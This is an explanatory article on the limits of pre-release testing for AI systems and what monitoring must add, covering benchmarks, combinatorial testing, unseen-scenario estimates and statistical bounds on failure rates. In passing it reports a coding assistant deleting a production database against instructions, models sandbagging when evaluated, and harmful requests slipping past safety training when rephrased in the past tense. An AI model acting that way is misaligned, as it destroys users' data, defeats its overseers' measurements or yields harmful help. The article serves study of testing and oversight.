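# Can testing before release cover every scenario of a complex AI system, and what must monitoring do instead?

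## What testing before release is asked to show

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) test their systems before releasing them, as carmakers and drug companies do. The results inform decisions about whether to release a system, who may use it, and what it may do without a person checking. Pre-deployment testing means any measurement of a system's abilities or behaviour before it enters real use. Monitoring means measuring the system and its effects once it is in at least partial real use.

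A scenario is a combination of input, user, tools, surroundings and history in which the system has to act. For example, a customer with a refundable ticket might open a chat with an airline's chatbot by typing "cancel my booking". It is a different scenario if someone using a relative's account types the same words forty messages into an argument, while the booking database keeps timing out. Test suites typically hold hundreds or thousands of scenarios, but a popular assistant encounters far more in a day. Someone still has to decide from the tests whether the system is ready. Can testing cover enough scenarios to justify releasing it, and if not, what must monitoring do instead?

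### The main kinds of test

The most familiar kind of test before release is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares models on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Its 165 tasks require web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps. In red-teaming, experts or automated attackers search for inputs that make a system misbehave. Unlike a benchmark, they can adapt their attacks to the system. Developers often test agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools with little supervision, in simulated environments. One is τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a mock customer-service desk where an agent deals with customers and a database, issues refunds and changes bookings. A developer can also give the system to a small group of real users and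 study what happens. Such a trial is already partial real use, so it belongs to monitoring as much as to testing.

Any of these tests can target either a model or a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks. A system combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat interface, for practical use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts data, tools, memory and human oversight among those components. It gives the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing. No single component seems to have failed, and a test of the model alone would have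 missed the problem.

The company that trains a model often cannot test the full system, because other companies build products around the model after its release. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a failure-mode analysis of extreme risks, warns that a safeguard may also go into use without being tested alongside the permissions and components that surround it, and therefore recommends assessing the whole configured system.

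### Three claims that a test may support

In 2025 a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, an incident that Rabanser and colleagues cite. Before release, a tester might have tried to establish three different things about such an assistant:

- a capability claim: it can delete a database;
- a propensity claim: it tends to delete databases, or to override instructions, in certain circumstances;
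- a rate claim: it will delete a database against instructions less often than, say, once in a million sessions.

The capability claim is the easiest to support. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task when it "tried". The framework separates competence (having the ability) from performance (showing it). Repeated success is therefore good evidence that a system has an ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because a clumsy prompt or a missing tool can hide what the system can do. In *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, Jo and Wilson (2025) point out that a benchmark score is an inference about capability, though people often present it as a direct measurement, and that the score can depend strongly on the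 evaluator's modelling assumptions.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes propensity as what a system tends to do. Researchers have measured it much less than capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) introduced benchmarks for four propensities, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity predicted differences in task performance. Propensity can therefore be measured, at least for mild traits that appear often. A tendency that appears once in a million sessions would not show up in a benchmark of ordinary size.

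A release decision needs a claim about the failure rate, which is the probability that one use of the system produces a defined bad outcome. At one failure in a million sessions, a product with ten million sessions a day fails about ten times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether the failure is a poor restaurant recommendation or a lost database. Pan and colleagues hold that any claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. They also complain that AI incident records rarely include the amount of use. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether ten deleted databases came from a thousand sessions or a billion.

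Tests give the least support to claims about how often a system will fail. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Bengio and colleagues find that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances like this for AI systems.

A high average score doesn't show that an agent is consistent on each task. An agent that scores 80% on a set of ten tasks may solve eight of them every time and the other two never, in which case a customer can avoid giving it those two. Or it may solve each task 80% of the time, in which case no task is safe to hand over unchecked. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by running each task several times, computing (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate on that task, and averaging over tasks. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if it succeeds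 half the time on every task. The agent scores 1 in the first case and 0.36 in the second. In the second case, if its runs are independent, it has a 99.97% chance of solving a given task at least once in five attempts but only a 33% chance of solving it all five times.

In one study, researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, through GAIA and τ-bench five times per task. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools and injected faults such as failed tool calls. Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, while the researchers' overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. That score is partly subjective, since a third of its consistency component rewards an agent for taking similar steps on every run, which many customers would not care about. Regardless of the weighting, agents that could solve a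 task often failed to do so consistently. Newer models broke fewer rules in the customer-service simulation, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

### Why methods for ordinary software do not carry over

Payroll software takes a known set of fields and returns the same payslip for the same entries. A tester can sort the possible entries into groups, test the boundaries of each group, and reasonably trust the software to handle the rest. Little of this works for a system that accepts any text or image. Bengio and colleagues use the term "open-ended domains" for settings with so many possible scenarios that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use.

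The same input can also produce different outputs. Rabanser and colleagues set deliberate randomness to zero wherever the models allowed it, and results still varied between runs. Rounding in the arithmetic and the load on shared servers can change an answer. Passing a test once is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for the payroll program.

Teachers who draft lesson plans and programmers who write code may rely on the same model, so Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) warn in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that audits of average performance need careful handling. A figure for all users together may describe neither group. Stein and Dunlop (2024) note in *Safe beyond sale* that performance may also change when someone connects the system to a web browser or a calculator, and they doubt that anyone can foresee what happens when two AI systems interact.

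Frequent updates make these problems worse. A developer may change the model, the product's standing instructions, or its tools. Pan and colleagues argue that every such change calls for retesting the parts it affects, because evidence from the old configuration may no longer be valid. By the time a thorough, year-long test programme finishes, its results may well describe a version that is no longer in use.

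### Test until safe, or release and watch

One simple answer is to hold a system back until tests prove it safe. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, described a possible order under which new models would come out once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines before companies may sell them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) had already examined what regulators could learn from the FDA about overseeing foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products.

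The order that President Trump signed in June 2026 fell far short of requiring proof. Fortune (2026) reported that it set up federal vetting of the most advanced systems for national security risks, for up to a month before release. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not see what the tests had to show.

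The opposite answer is to release the system, monitor it, and deal with problems as they appear. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a commentary on Hassett's remark, comes close to this position, though it accepts voluntary testing. Its main argument is that delay does harm. The FDA approved the heart drug propranolol three years after it was available in Europe and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The commentary cites estimates that this and related delays led to thousands of deaths a year. It adds that AI models are often replaced within 10 to 15 months, while a drug takes about 10 to 15 years to develop. It also raises the questions of what "safe" means, who defines it and how long it takes to prove.

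Those are fair questions, and supporters of regulation have faced them too. The AI Now Institute (2024) concluded that FDA-style approval translates best to finished applications. For base models, it found that identifying all possible harms in advance was a potentially intractable problem, and suggested that financial regulation might be a better guide. But the argument from delay is incomplete, because it includes the lives lost while a good drug awaited approval but omits the harm that approval prevented by stopping bad drugs.

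Monitoring also requires somebody to be in a position to see failures. Stein and Dunlop, who want far more monitoring, found in 2024 that companies and public bodies reported AI incidents only through voluntary programmes, which were less comprehensive than the mandatory ones in other industries. Some failures, such as the leak of a patient's records, are discovered too late to undo the harm.

### The evaluation gap

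A release decision can rely on tests only to the extent that they predict what happens after release. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. They attribute this gap to three limits of testing.

Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. In a multiple-choice test, a model can reach the right option by a shortcut, so its score overstates its ability. The answer key may also be wrong. Earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Scores can also be too low. In experiments, some models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

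Even a sound benchmark may predict behaviour in use poorly. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers tuned models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, while their benchmark scores stayed similar. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only in deployment. A narrower reading seems safer, because the researchers found the errors by measuring them, and a developer who had thought of the same measurement could have made it before release. This objection applies less easily to their medical example, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses in a study of more than 300,000 real interactions.

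Testers have limited time and cover only some of the tasks a system will face, and real tasks tend to be more complex and varied, according to *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026). As a partial remedy, the paper proposes measuring the level of difficulty a system can handle and comparing it with the difficulty of the job. Similarly, knowing that a high jumper clears two metres is more useful for predicting the next jump than knowing that the jumper has cleared 85% of their attempts. Other effects take time to appear. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) warns against mistaking short-term or AI-assisted performance for durable capability, and a test that lasts an afternoon cannot distinguish between them.

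Better benchmarks and more realistic conditions can shrink both of these problems, but they do less about the remaining limit, which is that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a system will fail. Bengio and colleagues give the example of harmful requests that got past a model's safety training when researchers put them in the past tense. Past-tense requests are easy to add to a test suite once somebody has thought of them. Until then, the model could refuse ten thousand harmful requests in the present tense without anyone learning of the weakness. The measured failure rate of zero would be accurate only for present-tense requests.

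## Listing the scenarios, and why the list is never complete

A tester who wants to avoid surprises like the past-tense requests must first list the scenarios to test. For a chatbot, the most literal list would contain every message a user could send. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens is typical. A message of 50 tokens, or two or three sentences, can therefore take 100,000⁵⁰, or 10²⁵⁰, forms. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10⁵⁰ messages would remain. A machine that had run a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10²⁷.

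Agents have the same problem even when the user's message stays the same. An agent that chooses among 10 actions at each of 50 steps has 10⁵⁰ possible paths, and the number grows if its tools can return different results.

Coverage is the share of a set of scenarios that the tests exercise, so a coverage percentage is meaningless unless the tester states the set. A suite of a million tests might cover all of the 40 most common requests, but its coverage of all possible 50-token messages is zero to more than 240 decimal places.

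Programmers met this problem long before AI. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, about 18 quadrillion. Each took tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

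The remark is not always literally true. A commentary on it, *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, points out that a tester can prove a function correct by trying every input if there are few enough. Dijkstra was criticizing the testing of a large system as a "black box", where the tester sees only the inputs and outputs. His remedy, in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970), was for the programmer to study a program's structure until it is clear that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. This is feasible for a multiplier because engineers designed its structure. But training sets the billions of numbers inside a language model, and nobody can yet read them well enough to reason from a few cases to all the rest.

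The remark is also consistent with a more modest aim, which is to show that failures are rare rather than absent. A company that needs only this can work with a large enough sample of the right kind.

### Shrinking the list

The computer scientist Alan Perlis was more hopeful. In a discussion with Dijkstra, he argued that much of a program's complexity is spurious and that the real problem is finding the right test cases. Software engineers have since developed two main ways to find them.

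Testers can sort inputs into equivalence classes, groups whose members should all work if one does. Suppose an airline charges a fee for cancelling less than 24 hours before departure. A tester can treat cancellations 3 days and 30 days ahead as equivalent, test one, and use the time saved to test cancellations just before and just after the 24-hour limit.

The other is combinatorial testing, which deals with factors that may cause trouble together. Take three factors in a cancellation: the type of ticket, the state of the booking database, and whose account it is. With two values each, they have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to cover every pair of values:

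| Test | Ticket | Database | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refundable | Working | Own |
| 2 | Refundable | Timing out | Relative's |
| 3 | Non-refundable | Working | Relative's |
| 4 | Non-refundable | Timing out | Own |

If the agent fails whenever the database times out on a relative's account, test 2 will reveal the failure regardless of the ticket. Engineers call this kind of table a covering array.

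The saving in tests grows quickly with the number of factors. Twenty factors with 4 values each have 4²⁰ combinations, about 10¹². But there are only 190 pairs of factors, each with 16 pairs of values, which makes 3,040 pairs of values in all. Each test covers 190 of them, so 16 tests would be enough if no pair of values appeared twice, which is rarely achievable. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, suggest multiplying the ideal number by as much as two or three, which gives 32 to 48 tests. Covering every combination of values in every set of four factors takes at least 256 tests. For every set of six, it takes at least 4,096, which a computer can run in an afternoon.

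### How many factors it takes to cause a failure

Combinatorial testing works only if failures depend on a few factors at a time. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began checking this in 1999. They went through records of real failures and counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each one.

In records from very different kinds of software, one or two conditions triggered most failures. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analysed 329 error reports from the development and testing of a large NASA system that managed scientific data. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) reports that a single condition triggered 67% of the NASA failures, one or two triggered 93%, and up to three triggered 98%. Among recalled medical devices, testing all pairs of settings would have caught 97% of the faults, and the most complex fault needed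 four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. A later NIST summary, *Our Research Program*, reports that six or fewer conditions triggered all or nearly all of the failures in thousands of reports.

If no failure depends on more than six factors, testing every combination of six factors is effectively as good as testing everything. The 2010 guide also warns against testing only pairs of factors, since this may miss 10% to 40% of a system's bugs, or more.

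The finding is impressive, but the records are incomplete. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough detail for the researchers to count the conditions. Failure reports also overrepresent simple failures, because a failure that requires nine conditions will seldom occur, and people who encounter it may never work out the cause. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo add two qualifications: each factor should have a small set of distinct values, and the software's behaviour should not depend on complex sequences of events.

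### Whether this carries over to AI

Both conditions are hard to meet with an AI system. Account type and database state have short lists of values, but a user's intent does not. A tester can list intent as "honest, confused or malicious" and test all three, but a malicious user may want a free flight, another passenger's address or an embarrassing screenshot, and may pursue any of them in countless ways. Each turn in a conversation also depends on the turns before it, so the order of events matters.

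Equivalence classes are also harder to trust, because a language model's training may not lead it to respond in the same way to inputs that a person would group together. Few people would have expected a change of tense to move a harmful request into a different class.

The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes two tools that find their lists of factors elsewhere. DeepCT covers combinations of activity among a network's artificial neurons, while CIT4DNN divides a compressed mathematical representation of the inputs into regions and covers combinations of those. These lists are finite, but it is unclear how a high coverage score relates to the failures a user would meet. All such methods also assume that most failures involve only a few factors, an assumption that *TestifAI* (2026) states explicitly.

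In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) directly tested how well pairwise testing works. They gave four small models 1,500 questions about photographs. They damaged the photographs in five ways, such as blurring, and the text of the questions in five ways, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths. For each question, that makes 40 single changes and 400 combinations of one photograph change with one text change. Because they ran all of these, they could check what any smaller suite would have missed.

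One of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, answered 540 questions correctly both in their original form and under each change applied alone. An engineer might reasonably have accepted all 540, but 29% of them failed under at least one combination of changes. In one case, a slight blur and a few misread letters were each harmless alone, but together they changed the answer from "black" to "brown". For the newer Qwen3-VL, 26% of such questions failed. When Wan and Wang reran the failed cases, about 90% failed again, so chance explains little of the result.

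The study then compared ways of choosing 25 tests per question. Covering arrays that included every pair of factors found 53% of the vulnerable questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 57% for Qwen3-VL. Testing the strongest damage first found 65% and 68%. Ordering the tests by what had made other models fail found about 80% for both, so records of past failures were more useful than an even spread of tests.

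These results don't strictly contradict the NIST rule. The experiment varied only four factors: the kind and strength of damage to the photograph, and the kind and strength of damage to the text. But a combination that caused a failure on one question caused none on most others, and the failures clustered on particular questions. The question was in effect a fifth factor, and it has no finite list of values. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for larger ones.

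Combinatorial testing is still worth using for the parts of an AI product that have short lists of possible values, such as languages, account types, permissions and tool faults. A few dozen tests will show whether the agent handles each pair of these values. Passing them all is much weaker evidence that the agent will handle the things customers might ask for.

### What complexity adds to size

Even a system that never changes can fail unexpectedly, simply because it has so many possible inputs. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe software that runs for months without trouble and then fails when its use jumps, because new customers enter combinations of values that nobody had entered before. The combination that triggers the failure was always possible, and a larger or better-chosen test suite could have included it.

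Complexity causes failures that are harder to list. The best-known account of failures that arise from interactions between parts is *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow's study of nuclear plants, chemical works and other hazardous systems. Some of these systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see at the time. Some are tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, which is why he called such accidents normal. In 1979, for example, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling water.

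Dijkstra pointed out that if each of *N* components is correct with probability *p*, the whole program is correct with a probability of about *p*ᴺ. With 100 components that are each 99% likely to be correct, that is 37%. But in the accidents Perrow describes, the whole system can fail even when each part does what its designers intended.

Suppose an airline's AI agent, fraud filter and payment service have each passed their own tests. The payment service is slow to confirm a refund, so the agent sends the request again. The filter checks each refund separately and approves both, so the customer gets the money twice. Vadlamani and colleagues note that deployed AI systems also interact with outside data sources and other automated systems. The airline may not know how some of these work.

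Critics of Perrow's theory point to aircraft carriers, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. They credit constant training and a habit of reporting small errors. Even if accidents are not inevitable, testing parts separately will still miss the double refund.

Users also adapt to a system. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had learned how to make it post abuse. Its developers could have listed abusive messages in advance, but users were sharing whatever worked. Well-meaning users adapt too. Office staff who find an assistant right every day for a month may stop checking its answers, and its mistakes then do more harm even though the assistant is no worse than before.

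Finally, the system or the world may change after the test. The first Ariane 5 rocket failed in 1996 because it reached a higher horizontal velocity than Ariane 4, which made a numerical conversion in its software fail. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo count this as a failure triggered by a single condition. That is among the simplest kinds of fault, but the condition had not arisen on Ariane 4. Similarly, an airline that rewrites its refund rules exposes its agent to conditions that were absent when it was tested.

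More tests of the same kind will gradually uncover more of the failures that come from size. They are unlikely to uncover the double refund unless someone connects the parts, and they can't uncover a fraud that people invent after the release.

### Estimating what the list leaves out

Testers cannot list the unknown scenarios, but they can estimate how often such scenarios will turn up. The method comes from the study of species. A naturalist who has caught 10,000 butterflies wants to know the chance that the next one will belong to a species not yet in the catch. The British statistician I. J. Good published an answer in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The Good–Turing estimate of that chance is the number of species caught exactly once, divided by the total number of butterflies caught.

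A company can treat conversations as butterflies and types of task as species. If 300 of 10,000 sampled conversations belong to task types that appear exactly once in the sample, the next conversation has an estimated 300/10,000, or about 3%, chance of being a new type.

If the 10,000 conversations had arrived in random order, each would have been equally likely to come last. The last one would have been new only if no other conversation in the sample shared its type. That is true of 300 of the 10,000, so the chance that the last conversation was new is 3%, and the chance for the next one should be nearly the same.

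Let type *y* make up a share *p* of all conversations. The chance that *y* is absent from *n* conversations and then appears in the next is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. Summing this over all types gives the expected chance that the next conversation is of a new type. Multiplying that sum by *n* + 1 gives the expected number of types that appear exactly once in *n* + 1 conversations, as *Forking* (2026) sets out. Dividing the observed number of such types by *n* + 1 therefore estimates the chance of a new type, without knowing how many types exist or how common they are.

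The 3% is a share of conversations, so about 30,000 of the next million would belong to types missing from the sample. They might be 30,000 different requests or a few hundred that recur. A related method, the Good–Toulmin estimate, predicts how many new types a further sample will contain, according to *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026).

Without such an estimate, testers can easily mistake a slowdown in new discoveries for a complete list. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that discoveries slow down long before they run out. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common types of task. After 3,000 conversations, the tester will have seen about 950 of them. About 50 types will still be unseen, but only about one conversation in 20 will reveal a new one. In practice, some types are rarer than others and can take far longer to appear.

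The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The sample consists of independent draws from the same mix of conversations that the system will meet. Scenarios that a test team invented do not qualify, and neither does a trial among the company's own engineers.
- The mix stays the same. A new feature, a new group of customers or an organised attack makes the old estimate unreliable.
- Whoever sorts the conversations does so consistently. Each mislabelled conversation may create a type of its own and inflate the result.
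- The types are narrow enough that seeing one conversation teaches something about the others, which is the assumption behind equivalence classes again.

The choice of types can change the answer completely. No request is ever new if they all count as "a customer wants something", but almost every request is new if each wording counts as a separate type. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applied the Good–Turing idea to wearable motion sensors. As the categories went from 14 activities to 78 combinations of activity, tilt and intensity, more of the data fell into categories with too few examples.

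With still finer categories, about 95% of the data fell into categories with fewer than five examples. The researchers found the same percentage in the primary diagnoses of 275 hospital admissions, and took the match as evidence of a general property of deployed AI. That conclusion seems too strong, because 275 admissions will leave few examples per category in any detailed list of diagnoses, and the researchers chose how finely to divide the sensor data. Their threshold of five is still useful, because a type that appeared once in the sample counts as seen even though a tester has learned very little about how the system handles it. The tests have therefore covered at most the other 97% of conversations well.

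The estimate also does not account for harm. The unseen 3% could consist of harmless requests, such as poems about unusual pets, or it could include a request that leads the system to empty a customer's account.

### Writing the coverage down

Coverage depends on the set, the system and the way of sorting, so the tester should record all three with the result. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, propose a similar record for comparing systems already in use. Their "evaluation contract" states the claim, the conditions under which it applies, how much use the evidence covers, how the events came to be recorded, and who controlled the data. They advise starting from the claim, because people who start from the data tend to claim whatever it seems to show.

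A coverage statement for the airline's agent might contain the following, with invented details:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Wrong refunds in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cancellations |
| System | Model version, standing instructions, and a refund tool with a limit of $500 |
| Set of scenarios | Cancellations by account holders, in English or Spanish |
| Source of the list | 10,000 conversations from a trial in May, sorted by two members of staff |
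| Tests | 3,000 cancellations replayed from the trial, and 48 constructed cases covering every pair of 20 factors |
| Estimated unseen share | 3% of conversations, with this way of sorting |
| Left out | Group bookings, phone calls, deliberate fraud |
| Testers | Airline staff; an outside auditor rescored 200 results |
| Expiry | Any change to the model, its instructions, its tools or the refund rules |

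An uninformative claim about testing usually omits one of these rows. "We covered 98% of scenarios" omits the set of scenarios the percentage is based on. "We completed all planned scenarios" includes a set, but that set is the test suite itself, so coverage is 100% by definition. A total of two million prompts may be 200 prompts, each reworded 10,000 times. If a product has its own tools and permissions, evidence about the underlying model is evidence about a different system.

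Averages can also mislead. For the 540 questions that Qwen2.5-VL had passed, only 0.5% of the combined tests failed, but 29% of the questions had at least one failure. A statement should give both figures. Technical measures can mislead in the same way. Wan and Wang cite earlier work in which exercising more of a network's neurons did not reliably find more defects.

Numbers collected for another purpose can also be mistaken for a measure of scenario coverage. Lin and colleagues discuss California's reports on self-driving cars, which recorded how many miles companies drove in tests and how often the automated system disengaged, or stopped driving. The companies chose their own routes and conditions, so few disengagements might reflect a good system or quiet roads.

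The quickest row to check is the one listing what the tests left out. In the airline's example, this row lists deliberate fraud as untested, so a manager can lower the refund limit or send large refunds to a person. If the row is blank, the manager can't tell which of those precautions to take.

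## Working out what a run of clean tests proves

Suppose the airline replays the 3,000 cancellations in its coverage statement and its agent gets every refund right. The measured failure rate is zero, but the agent may still fail sometimes. An agent that gets an average of one refund in 10,000 wrong would have about a 74% chance of getting all 3,000 right. But the airline can work out how high the true failure rate could be before a clean run would be very unlikely.

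### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that the agent fails one test. It passes with probability 1 − *p*, and if the tests are independent, it passes *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually draw the line at the value of *p* that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence.

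This is the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a particular complication can rule out only rates above about 3%.

The airline claimed fewer than 1 wrong refund in 1,000 cancellations, and 3,000 clean replays are just enough to support that claim. Its 48 constructed cases don't count towards the total, because the testers designed them to cover pairs of factors rather than drawing them at random from real cancellations.

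| Tests | 95% upper bound if all are clean | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 0.03% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 9.5% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. A company that runs 100,000 tests will therefore miss a one-in-a-million failure more than nine times out of ten.

A single failure weakens the bound considerably. The 95% upper bound is about 4.7/*n* with one failure in *n* tests and 6.3/*n* with two. If the agent had made one wrong refund in the 3,000 replays, the airline could claim only that the rate of wrong refunds is below about 1 in 630.

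The bound also applies only to whatever the testers counted as one test. If they counted single steps, and a session has 50 steps, a rate of 1 in 1,000 per step allows a failure in almost 5% of sessions.

Finally, a clean run proves less if the checker misses failures. If the checker catches only half of the wrong refunds, a clean run limits the rate of noticed failures to 3/*n* but the true rate only to 6/*n*. Checking can also take far longer than running the tests. A thousand copies of a chatbot could complete three million one-minute conversations in about two days, but a person who spent a minute on each would need about 25 working years to check them. The company will probably have another AI model check them, and then it needs to know what share of failures that model misses.

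### Software that must almost never fail

The same rule applies to hours of operation. Aviation's target for catastrophic errors is fewer than one per billion hours. If failures arrive at a constant rate, supporting a claim to meet that target takes 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

The target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite an estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems that could fail.

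Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would take about 114 years. A statistical test with reasonably low chances of passing a bad system or rejecting a good one would need three failures, which would take about 342 years.

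Engineers can also improve software by fixing each fault as it appears, but the improvement slows over time. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the total time on test grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so those that remain cause failures only rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing one of those faults barely improves the system, but there may be many of them.

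Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli argue that testing cannot establish this independence. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably record no joint failures. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

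Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. The same problem arises if an airline adds a second AI model to approve refunds. Two models that each miss 1 bad refund in 1,000 will together miss 1 in a million only if their mistakes are unrelated.

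Safety engineers have responded by requiring less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms must provide the rest of the protection. Thirty thousand clean, representative tests, a realistic number, would support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the general safety standard IEC 61508 also recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is difficult.

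### What earlier knowledge can add

The rule of three does not take into account what the tester knew before the first test. The rule shows that if the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, a clean run of 3,000 tests would happen at most one time in 20. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A manager is likely to ask for that probability, and to calculate it the tester has to start with a prior, which states how likely each possible failure rate seemed before testing. The tester then uses Bayes' theorem to combine the prior with the test results.

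Littlewood and Strigini begin with an observer who has practically no opinion. After *t*₀ clean hours, this observer should put the chance of at least *t* more clean hours at

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%. For a 50% chance of a billion more clean hours, the system must already have run for a billion hours without failing.

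A better-informed observer can be more confident. Littlewood and Strigini describe the prior with two numbers, *a* and *b*, which act roughly like *a* failures already seen in *b* hours of running. The chance of *t* more clean hours becomes

((*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))ᵃ.

They then ask what an observer would have to believe before testing to give a system an even chance of lasting a million hours after only 1,000 clean hours. One prior that works has *a* = 0.11 and *b* = 837, under which the system already has a 46% chance of lasting that long before the test begins. The test raises this only to 50%, so almost all of the confidence comes from the prior.

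Relying on a prior belief about a system's reliability is acceptable if good evidence supports it, such as years of use of a nearly identical system. A developer's general track record is much weaker support. If a development method has produced *n* successes in *n* attempts, and the observer had no earlier opinion about it, the expected chance of another success is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe releases in ten attempts, the next would have an 11/12 chance of being safe, or about 92%. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this calculation optimistic, because each new product differs from the last.

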